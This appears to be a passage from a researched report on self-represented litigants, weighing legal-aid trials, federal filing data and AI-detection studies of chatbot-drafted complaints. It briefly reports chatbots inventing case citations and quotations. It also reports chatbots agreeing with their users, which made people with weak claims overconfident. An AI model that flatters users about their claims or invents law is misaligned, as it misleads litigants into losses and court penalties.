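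Ana's own claim would be little better, because the company warned her. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host, over a ChatGPT answer to a journalist that falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because it had warned users that answers could be wrong, and partly because the journalist had not believed this one. Ana did believe hers, which might distinguish her case. But the landlord could also use the company's warning, which helps show that the company was careful, as evidence that Ana was not.

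Makers could still become liable if Nippon wins its suit, a state passes something like New York's original bill, or courts decide that a chatbot which invents cases is a defective product. This would matter most in large disputes. Nippon says it has lost $300,000, which is enough to justify suing one of the world's richest technology companies. Ana's landlord has lost $1,000, which would pay for less than four hours of an average lawyer's time. He could instead ask the judge already hearing his case to order Ana to pay it, which would take only a page or two.

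## What legal help did for unrepresented people before chatbots

To judge how much a chatbot helps Ana, we need some idea of how much legal help benefited people before chatbots. Researchers have studied that question for decades, usually by using old case files to compare people who had lawyers with people who did not. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, list dozens of these comparisons, on subjects from asylum to car insurance, and argue that almost none of them shows how much difference a lawyer makes.

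### Why the obvious comparison misleads

People with lawyers differ from people without them in ways that affect who wins. A lawyer who earns a share of the winnings has reason to take strong cases and turn away weak ones. Free services also select their cases. The US Board of Immigration Appeals ran a volunteer programme that picked the strongest appeals, and the Board then credited the volunteers with the good results.

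Clients also select themselves. Someone who phones one office after another until a lawyer agrees to help probably also keeps documents and explains things clearly. Greiner and Pattanayak call these people "Go-Getters" and suspect they would do better than average even without a lawyer. Court files don't record persistence, so researchers can't adjust for it. Adjusting for education instead may not help, because it predicted very little in Greiner and Pattanayak's data.

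The bias can also make lawyers look less helpful than they are. In seven of more than a dozen studies of American juvenile courts, children with lawyers were more likely to be locked up or removed from home. The lawyers are unlikely to have caused this. Judges could not lock up a child for long without appointing a lawyer or getting a valid waiver, so they probably appointed lawyers mainly when they already expected a severe outcome. Since nobody knows which bias is strongest in a given study, readers cannot correct the figures simply by lowering them.

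Many studies also count only cases that reached a hearing, so they may leave out cases that a lawyer settled or hopeless ones that the lawyer persuaded a client to drop.

Comparisons between chatbot users and non-users have the same weakness, because the users may be unusually determined or may have claims that several lawyers have already refused.

### What random assignment does

Legal aid offices have to turn people away, and a few have let researchers decide by lottery which eligible applicants are offered a lawyer. The lottery makes the two groups roughly alike in the strength of their claims, their persistence, and even traits that nobody can measure. If the groups' results then differ by more than luck would explain, the offer of a lawyer must be the cause.

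Some people who are offered a lawyer never take up the offer, and some who are not offered one find help elsewhere. Comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not keeps the test fair, but it usually understates the effect of a lawyer on the people who get one. The standard correction divides the difference in results between the two groups by the difference in the share of people who had lawyers. This assumes that the offer affected results only by getting people a lawyer.

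### Manhattan tenants

The first randomised trial in an American housing court began in September 1993. A paralegal looked for poor tenants being sued for unpaid rent in the queue at the clerk's office in Manhattan. A staff lawyer checked that each tenant faced eviction and might benefit from representation, then opened an envelope showing whether the tenant had been randomly assigned a lawyer. Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, followed 268 tenants, half of whom were supposed to get a lawyer. The lawyers were volunteers, mostly from corporate firms. Few knew any housing law, but Legal Aid Society staff supervised them closely.

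Landlords won judgments against 32% of the tenants assigned a lawyer and 52% of the others. About 16% of the tenants assigned a lawyer defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 28% of the others. The cases with assigned lawyers lasted about a month longer, but only 13% led to a further motion after judgment, for example to delay an eviction or undo a settlement, compared with 29% of the other cases.

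The article's abstract reports judgments against 22% of tenants with a lawyer and 51% of those without, a wider gap of 29 points. Those figures seem to come from sorting all 268 tenants by whether they actually had a lawyer (80 did and 188 did not), which would reintroduce the selection problem. Only 56% of the tenants assigned a lawyer got one, because staff had at first marked some cases as needing only advice or a paralegal. In the comparison group, 4% found a lawyer themselves. Applying the standard correction to the 20-point gap gives an effect of about 38 points, larger than the gap in the abstract. That is probably too high, since some tenants without a lawyer may have benefited from advice or a paralegal.

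The programme's staff told the researchers that the lawyers had worked out how much rent tenants actually owed and negotiated time to pay it. The lawyers had also pressed the welfare agency for missing rent money and won rent reductions where landlords had been slow with repairs. Most of this required some legal knowledge, but little of it involved legal arguments that need case citations. Seron and colleagues also thought that a lawyer's mere presence in court might matter a good deal.

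The trial's researchers tracked court orders and could not tell how many families lost their homes. The screening also favoured tenants whom a lawyer could help, so the effect might be smaller among tenants in general. But the judges had a reputation for helping people without lawyers, which probably narrowed the gap between tenants with and without them.

### Unemployment benefits in Boston

Greiner and Pattanayak got a very different result. They worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised Harvard law students represented people at hearings over unemployment benefits. Between 2008 and 2010, 207 people who had phoned the bureau entered a lottery. The bureau offered to represent 78 of them and gave the other 129 the names of other services.

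Of the people who got an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of the rest. That difference could easily be luck, since the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) ran from 6 percentage points worse to 16 points better. The clearer effect was a delay of roughly two weeks, presumably because the students needed time to prepare. A two-week delay is a serious problem for someone with a good claim and no wages, and the researchers concluded that callers might have been financially better off without the offer.

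The researchers had three possible explanations. First, the callers may already have been people who could manage alone. Among those refused help who were appealing against a denial of benefits, 65% won, compared with 47% across Massachusetts. Second, the hearings were accessible to beginners, because officials collected the documents and the judge started the questioning. Third, the disputes may have been simple enough for a layperson to handle. The researchers suspected that the first explanation mattered a good deal.

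But the trial tested an offer of help from one office in a city with several others. Around 39% of the people whom the bureau turned away seem to have found someone else to represent them. When the researchers tried to estimate the effect of having any representative, the interval ran from 14 points worse to 23 points better, which they called "so wide as to be useless".

An earlier study of Boston-area hearings, without random assignment, estimated the gain from representation at 19 to 24 points. Greiner and Pattanayak contrast this with their trial's result to show how badly selection can distort estimates. They are right about that risk, but their trial's interval includes most of the 19-to-24-point range, so it doesn't show that the earlier estimate was wrong.

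### Two Massachusetts eviction trials

Unlike those two trials, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared a small amount of help with a large amount. It studied 184 people facing eviction north of Boston, most of whose court cases ended in a specialised Housing Court. Everyone first attended a class or met a lawyer. The classes lasted 60 to 90 minutes and included help filling in an answer to the landlord's suit and a request for the landlord's evidence.

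Through the lottery, 85 people then got an offer of full representation, and the other 99 got a referral to a "lawyer for the day", who could help them negotiate at the courthouse but could not argue before the judge. Those offered full representation got about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time each, and those referred got about 1.7. Nearly the same share of each group kept their homes, 33% of those offered full representation and 34% of those referred.

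The same researchers ran a trial in a Massachusetts District Court, which handles many kinds of case. The comparison group got a class and help with forms, but almost none of them had a lawyer afterwards. Full representation made a large difference. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people offered full representation.

| | Housing Court | District Court |
|---|---|---|
| How people entered the trial | They phoned the legal aid office | The office wrote to people facing eviction suits |
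| Screening | Little | Only cases where a lawyer might change the result |
| Help for the comparison group | Class or meeting, then a lawyer for the day | Class only |
| Kept their homes | 33% v 34% | 66% v 38% |
| Average saving, in months of rent | 1.8 v 1.6 | 9.4 v 1.9 |
| Asked for a jury | 18% v 9% | 81% v 74% |
| Tenant's motions before judgment, per case | 0.18 v 0.16 | 1.4 v 0.81 |

In the Housing Court, under two hours of a lawyer's time did as well as twelve, which could mean that limited help works. But people in the District Court who got only the class kept their homes about as often as people in the Housing Court, so perhaps the Housing Court lawyers, whether full-time or for the day, achieved little. Greiner and colleagues could not decide between these readings, and they warned that comparing two different courts is risky.

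The District Court office looked for winnable cases, which may explain much of the difference. The legal aid office in the Housing Court trial agreed with this explanation. The researchers replied that if even some of that office's unscreened cases had been winnable, full representation should have produced at least a small gain, yet the two groups' results were almost identical. That is a fair point, but a trial of 184 people could easily miss a small gain.

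The Housing Court may also have left lawyers little to do. Almost every case had to go through a session with a court employee called a housing specialist, who investigated the facts, suggested terms and predicted what the judge would decide. Of 137 cases that went to court, only seven had a hearing with evidence. The tenants' lawyers there went along with this system, seeking settlements and rarely asking for a jury, while the District Court lawyers fought their cases.

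Two trials from 1972 give this explanation some support. In one juvenile court, offering children a lawyer cut findings of delinquency from 56% to 40%. In another, the offer had no visible effect, and the researchers blamed informal proceedings in which the judge discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

Still, the two Massachusetts trials were small and had conflicting results. Princeton University (2022) made the same complaint when it reported on a much larger programme in New York City, which gradually extended free lawyers to poor tenants. Cassidy and Currie (2022), in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, used court data from 2016 to 2019 and found that tenants who gained a lawyer did better. Jack Landry's *The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions* compares zip codes that already had the programme with those still waiting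 for it, and estimates that it reduced evictions by 23 percentage points. Neither study assigned lawyers at random, but eligibility depended on the roll-out rather than on the tenant's own persistence. Together with the Manhattan trial, they are strong evidence that full representation helps many tenants facing eviction.

### Which part of a lawyer's work matters

The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur pooled earlier studies to find out what lawyers contribute at hearings and trials. She distinguished knowledge of the law from what she called relational expertise, or skill in dealing with the people and routines of a court. In the version she published in 2015, she concluded that lawyers make the most difference when they guide people through procedures that lawyers find simple, and when their presence gets a court to follow its own rules. Skill in complicated legal argument seemed to matter less.

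Sandefur tried to allow for selection by calculating a range of possible effects instead of a single number. After reading an earlier draft, Greiner and Pattanayak doubted that anyone could learn so much from studies without random assignment. They objected that the ranges were wide and that nothing showed where in each range the true effect lay. Her conclusion is therefore best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

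The jury requests in the District Court trial fit this explanation well. People with and without lawyers asked for juries at similar rates (81% and 74%), but those with lawyers did far better. Greiner and colleagues suggest that the threat of a jury trial is more credible when it comes from a lawyer, so a similar request may have helped tenants with lawyers more. The lawyers also filed more motions, so credibility can't be the whole explanation.

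### Forms, guides and help with drafting

In the older research, the closest thing to a chatbot is help with paperwork alone, but none of these trials compared it with no help at all. Seron and colleagues planned to test advice and paralegal help as cheaper alternatives to a lawyer, but dropped the plan after staff decided they couldn't reliably tell which kind of help each tenant needed. In each Massachusetts trial, both groups could get help with forms, so that help cannot explain any difference between them.

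In the District Court trial, people who got the class and the forms kept their homes 38% of the time, 28 percentage points below the rate for people who were also offered a lawyer. A comparison from a California trial court found that help with drafting the answer to an eviction suit had no measurable effect on how cases ended, though this evidence is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to get help.

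Results were worse in the federal courts, where people who sued without a lawyer between 1998 and 2017 lost 96% of the time, according to a 2018 study by Mitchell Levy reported in the ABA Journal. The figure is weak evidence of how much a lawyer would have helped them. Lawyers had presumably turned down many of these claims because they were weak, and a win rate doesn't capture the value of a good settlement.

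Levy also found that the special services some federal trial courts had introduced for people without lawyers had not raised those people's win rates. The services may still have spared people confusion and saved court staff time. But if most of the claims were legally weak, even excellent instructions would barely have changed the win rate.

### What this predicts for a tool that mainly drafts

A drafting tool should help most when failing to file a document would decide the case. Ana would probably have lost automatically if she had filed nothing, so even a mediocre answer is worth a lot to her. Some documents also take effect however clumsily they are written. In the Massachusetts eviction cases, a tenant who asked for the landlord's evidence within a week of the suit's entry automatically got a two-week postponement.

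After that, the expected gain shrinks. Someone still has to negotiate in the courthouse corridor, notice that the landlord has miscalculated the rent, or convince the other side that the case could go to trial. Better drafting should also add little where officials already do much of the work, as in the Boston unemployment hearings. Early figures from the chatbot period are at least consistent with this. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that AI-flagged complaints cited more law but did not win more often, though that comparison has the selection problem too.

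Chatbots have no waiting list or income test, so they may reach people whom legal aid offices miss. But people do not always use free help, even when it is easy to find. In the Housing Court trial, more than 40% of comparison-group members whose cases went to court never used the lawyer for the day, although most of them came to court and the programme's desk was easy to see.

Forecasts of how much chatbots will help could be too pessimistic if they are based on classes and forms. A chatbot can answer a question at midnight, explain a settlement offer line by line and rehearse a hearing with Ana as often as she likes, none of which a 90-minute class can do. If lawyers' main advantage is knowing procedures that are simple once someone explains them, a good chatbot could give her a fair amount of that advantage, although it could not stand beside her in court.

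The older evidence also suggests that case citations were not the most valuable part of the chatbot's help to Ana. A tenant mostly needs dates, photographs and the right form to avoid an automatic loss and tell the judge about the broken heating or the leaking roof. Ana risked a penalty over the third case for what was probably a small improvement in her chances. Kotchka and the Wilcoxes had less choice about citing cases because they were appealing.

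## What has changed in court since people began using chatbots

In the year to September 2025, people without lawyers took part in 41,490 new civil cases in the US federal trial courts, not counting suits by prisoners, compared with a yearly average of 23,210 from 2005 to 2022. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) argues that the rise is hard to explain without chatbots, but doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots caused it.

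Most of the research so far concerns people who start lawsuits in federal court. Ana is a defendant in a state court, so this research applies to her only indirectly.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy worked from official records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases. They left out prisoners, who file under different rules. They also left out organised mass litigation, because one episode in northern Florida had added 196,000 filings to a single year's count. They matched the cases to 46 million entries from court dockets, which list what happens in each case, including motions, replies, orders and hearing dates.

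For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in the fiscal year that began in October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. It then rose to 14.5% and, a year later, to 16.8%.

| | Before chatbots | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with an unrepresented party | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases a year with only the plaintiff unrepresented | 19,705 | 39,167 |
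| Cases a year with only the defendant unrepresented | 4,650 | 3,896 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of an unrepresented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Unrepresented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Unrepresented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The "before" periods differ slightly from row to row, and the last four rows cover only cases that ended within 180 days. Shah and Levy used that cut-off because simply comparing closed cases would make recent ones look faster than old ones. For example, a case filed in mid-2025 that had ended by December must have ended quickly. They also dropped cases that were too new to be tracked for the full 180 days.

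Nearly all the growth in self-representation came from plaintiffs, mostly in the kinds of case that people without lawyers already brought. Shah and Levy sorted 86 case categories by how often people represented themselves before 2022. They classed civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination as "simple", and patents, product liability and insurance as "complex". The unrepresented share rose sharply in the simple categories and barely changed in the complex ones. Many simple cases begin with a complaint that follows a standard template, so a drafting tool should help most there.

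They explain the pattern with a small economic model, in which people hire a lawyer if the lawyer is worth more to them than the fee. Suppose the fee is $5,000 and a lawyer is worth $5,500 to a plaintiff, counting the better result and the hours of work saved, so she hires one. If a chatbot can do $1,000 worth of that work, the lawyer is worth only $4,500 to her, and she files alone. Other people, who could neither pay the fee nor face the work, now file when they would once have given up.

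The model is sensible, but causes other than AI could produce the same result. This plaintiff would also file alone if the fee rose to $6,000, and she might if her household budget were tighter. Whatever the cause, one would expect the growth to appear where self-representation was already common.

### Busier cases, familiar results

Federal courts have not visibly slowed down, since about the same share of unrepresented cases ended within 180 days as in 2015 to 2019. But by the second quarter of 2025, the average case in the simple categories had 24.3 docket entries during those 180 days, up from 16.4. The average in the complex categories hardly changed (19.0 to 19.2). The number of cases also rose, so total docket entries per court from unrepresented cases were 158% above their earlier average. These figures come from the 54 federal districts that publish full docket data, which handle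 roughly 80% of such cases.

Docket entries include the opponent's papers and the judge's orders, so the count doesn't show who is producing the extra documents. Cases in which both sides have lawyers also rose from 18.2 entries to 22.5, possibly because lawyers use AI too. Arbel warned in 2025 that gains in people's access to justice might be offset by courts delivering it less well. The length of cases has stayed steady, which suggests that this hasn't yet happened in federal court, although judges may be keeping up only by working harder.

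Shah and Levy see little sign that the quality of cases has changed. If easier filing were bringing in weaker cases, judges would probably dismiss more of them. The dismissal rate rose only from 60% to 63%, and the settlement rate rose by the same amount.

The fall in losses from 19% to 13% may be good news for people without lawyers. But part of it could come from a change in who the litigants are, if the outcome figures include unrepresented defendants, as the categories suggest. Defendants made up about 18% of unrepresented cases before chatbots and only 9% in 2025. Defendants often lose by default, whereas a plaintiff with a weak case is more likely to have it dismissed, so a smaller share of defendants would mean fewer recorded losses even if nobody's chances had improved.

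### How much of the writing comes from chatbots

To check whether AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. They picked 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The flagged share then rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The last figure represents 36 complaints, so with sampling error the true share could be from about 13% to 24%.

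The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, which some accounts get wrong. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, for example, describes all 1,600 as filings by people without lawyers. The sample probably contains too few filings by such people, because it comes from a public archive that users of a browser extension fill as they download court papers, and those users are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. The 18% therefore doesn't measure the share of unrepresented plaintiffs who used a chatbot. If they use AI more than lawyers do, that share is probably higher than 18%.

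Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Stanford researchers collected complaints from four state courts and found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of those they examined from Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, in 2026. The figure was close to zero in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same proportion for Santa Clara and San Francisco together, excluding debt collection suits.

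*Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (Focal News, 2026) reports that 72% of complaints from people without lawyers in Santa Clara showed signs of AI in 2026, up from 19% in 2024. The share for lawyers' complaints was about a third. Many of the people who build AI products live in Santa Clara, so 72% is probably well above the national figure.

To find text they knew a machine had produced, the Stanford researchers started with court papers in which judges had found fictitious citations, nearly 1,000 of them by Focal News's account, and added a set of comparison documents. They estimated how many new complaints looked more like the papers with invented cases than like papers from before ChatGPT. Someone who files an invented case has probably pasted in a chatbot's answer with little editing, so this method may miss people who rewrite its answers.

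### Whether the detectors can be trusted

Georgetown Law calls AI detection a "suspect research method". It points out that Pangram is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect how it works, and that the one benchmark Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy didn't include legal text. Other detectors have wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers, many of whom may have no lawyer. One study found that paraphrasing machine-written text can cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

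The Stanford researchers found even worse instability. Depending on its settings, a single detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara. Legal writing uses many stock phrases and a narrow vocabulary, which gives a detector less evidence to use. Pangram and a rival program, EditLens, either failed on court papers or needed a lot of tuning.

Similar problems occur outside law. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of scientific writing, found that the latest version of Pangram caught only 32% of machine-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from a PDF. Court complaints are also PDFs, though they are much closer to ordinary prose than proofs are.

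Shah and Levy's own check removes most of the worry about false alarms, because the 800 older complaints were legal documents and Pangram wrongly flagged only one. This result is more reassuring about lawyers' prose than about immigrants writing without help, since the sample probably included few of them. Missed cases would mean that the true level of AI use is higher than 18%, which does little to weaken the claim that use is growing.

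So the upward trend is fairly reliable, but it would be unwise to depend on any single percentage, including the 72%. A judge would have a very weak basis for using a detector to decide whether Ana had used a chatbot.

### Do complaints that read like a chatbot's do worse?

Cohen-Sasson compared only complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, to see whether those that looked machine-written fared differently from the rest.

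His sample contained 12,842 complaints filed by plaintiffs without lawyers from 2018 to 2025. They came from civil rights cases and a group the courts call "Other Statutory", where self-representation had grown most. He measured three features that earlier research had linked to AI prose, rather than using a commercial detector. The features were sentences of similar length, frequent use of words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. He ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those with an average rank above the 75th percentile.

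Some people write like that without any help, and the measure also flagged complaints from before ChatGPT. The increase over that earlier level is therefore the useful figure. It was 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's style.

Cohen-Sasson offers four checks on the measure. One is that the flagged share rose in step with the number of ChatGPT users, but any two things that grow steadily will appear to move together. A more convincing check is that all three features now appear in the same complaint far more often than chance would predict. They appeared together in 2.1% of complaints before ChatGPT and 8.3% afterwards, as one would expect if a single new tool were producing all three.

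The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the unflagged ones. They were also more likely to come from people whose names hadn't appeared in the sample before (79% against 70%), so a few habitual litigants can't account for them.

The flagged complaints did worse in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Nearly 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the others. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, but the flagged cases were too few to conclude much from this. Plaintiffs won three of 47, and one more win would have reversed the order.

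Cohen-Sasson suggests three reasons for the dismissals. A chatbot may add citations and formal language without supplying the specific, believable account of events that a federal complaint most needs. It may also make filing so easy that people bring cases they would otherwise have dropped. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a weak claim may become more confident in it, as Nippon says happened to Dela Torre. His data can't separate these explanations, and they would call for different remedies, since better prompts might improve a badly told story but wouldn't help a claim that the law doesn't recognise.

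Timing may also explain some or all of the gap in dismissals. Flagged complaints are concentrated in the most recent part of the period, when people used chatbots most. A recent case that has already ended must have ended early, and early endings are mostly dismissals. So even if chatbots made no difference, flagged complaints would show more dismissals than unflagged ones, many of which date from 2023 and have had time to settle or reach a judgment. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending cases are a problem for his outcome figures. Following each complaint for the same number of days, as Shah and Levy did, would show how much of the gap remains.

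The comparison group also has a weakness. If people across the country use chatbots about as much as they do in Santa Clara, many of the unflagged complaints from 2025 also had a chatbot's help, but the people who filed them edited the results or only asked for advice. In that case, Cohen-Sasson found only that people who left a chatbot's prose unedited did worse than people who used one lightly or not at all, not that AI-assisted complaints fail in general.

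### How both studies can be right

Shah and Levy found almost no change in how cases end, while Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI end badly more often. The two findings are mathematically compatible.

Flagged complaints make up about 17.5% of the closed cases in Cohen-Sasson's main comparison. If chatbots caused the whole gap of 7.5 percentage points in dismissals, the overall dismissal rate would rise by 17.5% of 7.5 points, or 1.3 points. Shah and Levy saw a rise of three points in a series that fluctuates from quarter to quarter, so their data could easily include a 1.3-point effect that no one noticed.

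A comparison between periods also combines everyone who files. Chatbots might bring in some hopeless claims while helping people with sound ones explain themselves, and these effects would partly cancel out in the totals. A comparison within a period is better at showing differences between groups of complaints, but it can't show which people would have written a worse complaint without a chatbot and which would have filed nothing.

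The studies also differ in scope. Shah and Levy cover every type of case but follow each one for only its first 180 days, while Cohen-Sasson covers two types and has no fixed cut-off. Their win rates aren't comparable. Shah and Levy count wins as a share of all cases that ended, however they ended, which gives a figure below 1%, while Cohen-Sasson counts only cases in which one side clearly won.

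### The economy and politics

Georgetown Law's main objection to Shah and Levy is that they attribute to AI a rise that has older causes. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. Georgetown Law argues that "people who are falling behind on debts get sued" and that someone who can't pay a $2,000 card bill can't afford a lawyer.

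If that argument held in federal court, the number of defendants without lawyers would have risen there, but it fell. The argument may well hold in state courts, where debt collectors file most of their suits, but it doesn't explain why the number of federal plaintiffs without lawyers doubled.

Cohen-Sasson found that the share of unrepresented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. If hard times were producing more plaintiffs who had a claim but no money for a lawyer, one would expect that share to rise. Applied to his filing counts, the shares imply that plaintiffs with waivers increased by about 31% and those without by about 72%, so most of the additional plaintiffs could apparently afford the $405 filing fee. This weakens the economic explanation but doesn't rule it out, because many people can find $405 but not $5,000 for a lawyer.

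The reply also says that during the last recession, before people began using chatbots, filings by people without lawyers rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, and their share of the federal docket grew from 10% to 14%. Shah and Levy describe the same years as stable and cite earlier research that found the recession had no effect. If Georgetown Law has read their data correctly, "stable" is too strong. But the latest rise is larger. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022, including the recession years.

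Its point about timing is somewhat persuasive, because filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In Cohen-Sasson's figures, unrepresented plaintiffs brought 13.1% of cases in the last four quarters before ChatGPT's release, above the long-run average of 11.3%. But he estimates that their share, which had been growing by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, grew by three points a year after the release. The growth sped up gradually, with no sudden jump in late 2022. That fits the way people take up a new technology, though it would also fit a slowly worsening economy.

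Politics better explains the increase in 2025, the biggest of any year, which came after a new administration took office in January. Georgetown Law notes that the federal consumer protection bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions by October and that the Justice Department's civil rights division lost 70% of its lawyers. When the government stops suing on people's behalf, more of them may have to sue for themselves. A court attorney in Minnesota told The New York Times that filings by people other than prisoners had risen by half from around March.

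A rough comparison of the yearly counts suggests that the change of administration can't explain the whole increase. Fiscal 2025 had 18,280 more cases than the average before chatbots, but fiscal 2024, which ended before the election, was already about 8,270 above that average. The change of administration might explain some of the other 10,010, though neither study shows how many. A retreat by federal agencies would show up in civil rights and consumer cases, which are also where a drafting tool should help most.

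Georgetown Law accuses Shah and Levy of concluding more than they can prove. They say plainly that they haven't identified a causal effect, but they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion, so the complaint has some basis. They also call filings by lawyers "essentially flat", but their own totals show growth of about 13,000 a year, or 7%. This growth among people who hire lawyers suggests that something besides chatbots was increasing litigation generally.

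Chatbots probably explain a good part of the rise in self-representation. The change in trend, the shift towards plaintiffs and first-time filers, and the signs of AI in the complaints all support this. But a complaint can show signs of AI even if the person would have filed it without a chatbot. A third of the lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara showed such signs, and those lawyers would presumably have gone to court anyway.

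### Clearer papers

Judges have noticed clearer filings, an improvement the outcome figures don't measure. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, links the extra filings partly to AI because she sees people using it, and she also sees better-drafted complaints. According to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*, she often finds an argument written with a chatbot's help easier to follow, even with errors, than one the litigant wrote alone. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that many other judges also find such cases easier to rule on.

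Judge Michael Scudder of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote in a decision quoted by The Decoder that AI offers "great promise" for people who can't pay a lawyer or represent themselves effectively. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of tools for catching invented law, quotes a warier 2025 ruling by a federal judge in Virginia, who wrote that AI helps people without lawyers draft "voluminous pleadings" and makes those papers more likely to contain invented law.

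These impressions are plausible, though judges may remember the best and worst filings more than the ordinary ones. Under liberal construction, a judge has to search an unrepresented person's complaint for a possible claim, even if it rambles. If a chatbot has already put the events in order and named the law involved, the judge is less likely to miss a good claim.

However, a case that is easier to rule on isn't always better for the person who filed it, because a clear complaint also makes it obvious when the court has no power to hear the case or the law gives no remedy. Some of the early dismissals in Cohen-Sasson's sample may be cases that the plaintiff would have lost anyway, where the judge could see why sooner. An earlier dismissal could help both sides a little, since a hopeless case costs more the longer it lasts.

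Good writing can also hide problems in a court filing. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who worked on the state court study, told reporters that AI could improve complaints by people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. But he also worries about arguments that cite only real cases and still shouldn't be relied on. His colleague Riana Pfefferkorn, who wasn't involved in the study, cautioned that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality", according to Focal News.

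### Filing, being heard and getting something

"Access to justice" can mean at least three things here: being able to file a case, getting a judge to consider its substance, and coming away with money, a court order or, in Ana's case, her home. The evidence for these three is very uneven.

Access to filing has almost certainly improved. People without lawyers now take part in about 18,000 more federal cases a year than they used to, many apparently for the first time, and their complaints look more professional. Cohen-Sasson calls this access to drafting, and argues that it has some value even for those who lose, because a person who puts a grievance before a court takes part in a public institution that would otherwise have ignored them. This argument has some merit, though the people they sue may object to bearing the expense.

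It is much less clear whether more people get a proper hearing. A higher proportion of flagged complaints ended before the defendant answered, and in those cases the plaintiff usually got little more than a ruling on whether the complaint was good enough to proceed. But there are now so many more cases that the number getting past this stage has probably risen too.

The number of unrepresented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. That is about 2,000 more settlements a year, even if no individual's chances improved. Nobody knows how good these settlements were, since a defendant may pay a little to be rid of a weak claim, and a plaintiff with a strong claim may accept too little for lack of advice. Outright wins remain very rare, at fewer than 40 a quarter among the cases that ended quickly.

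Some people have won with a chatbot's help. In 2025 NBC News reported on Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, who faced eviction from her trailer home. She lost her jury trial with a lawyer provided by a tenants' organisation, then prepared an appeal herself with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. She got the eviction overturned and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties and back rent. NBC also interviewed Staci Dennett, a small business owner in New Mexico, who used ChatGPT to argue a dispute over an unpaid debt and reached a settlement.

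White's case is striking because she did better with the chatbot than she had with a lawyer, and did so on appeal, where legal argument matters most. But one success proves little. The appeal judges may have seen a mistake in the trial that any competent brief would have pointed out. Reporters also look for surprising victories, so the many people who filed something similar and lost are much harder to find.

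The Boston and Massachusetts trials suggest a better test. A court's help desk could offer tenants who have just received an eviction suit a lottery in which half get a good chatbot and an hour's instruction in using it, and half get the usual leaflets. Researchers would count how many in each group answered on time and how many still had their homes a year later. Shah and Levy cite roughly similar experiments on writing, customer service, consulting and job hunting, in which AI made people more productive and often helped the less able ones most. The less able did not benefit most in software development or running a small business. The same may be true of lawsuits, because an opponent can answer back and a beginner has to recognise bad advice before acting on it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how far people should rely on legal AI, found no research on whether litigants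 without lawyers can judge the quality of what a chatbot writes for them.

A trial like this gets harder to run every year. The Boston result was already hard to interpret because many people in the comparison group found help elsewhere. Today most of the tenants who lost the lottery could also use a chatbot on their phones. Researchers might have to compare a well-designed legal assistant with whatever people already use. A court would learn from that comparison whether to build one, but not how much Ana gained from hers.

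## How often models invent law, and whether a layperson can catch it

Judges who hold Ana to a lawyer's standard assume that she could have found the chatbot's mistake before she filed. If she couldn't have, a fine punishes her for lacking legal training. Whether she could have depends largely on the kind of mistake, because a beginner can find some in five minutes and others would take a trained reader an hour.

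### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is a nonexistent case, like Ana's third. Looking it up in a reliable source is usually enough to expose it.

An invented quotation is a little harder to catch because the case is real. *Who Checks the Citations?*, which classified errors from actual court filings, describes a plaintiff in Colorado who attributed an invented sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. The decision does deal with that subject, so someone who skimmed it would probably not have noticed that the sentence wasn't there.

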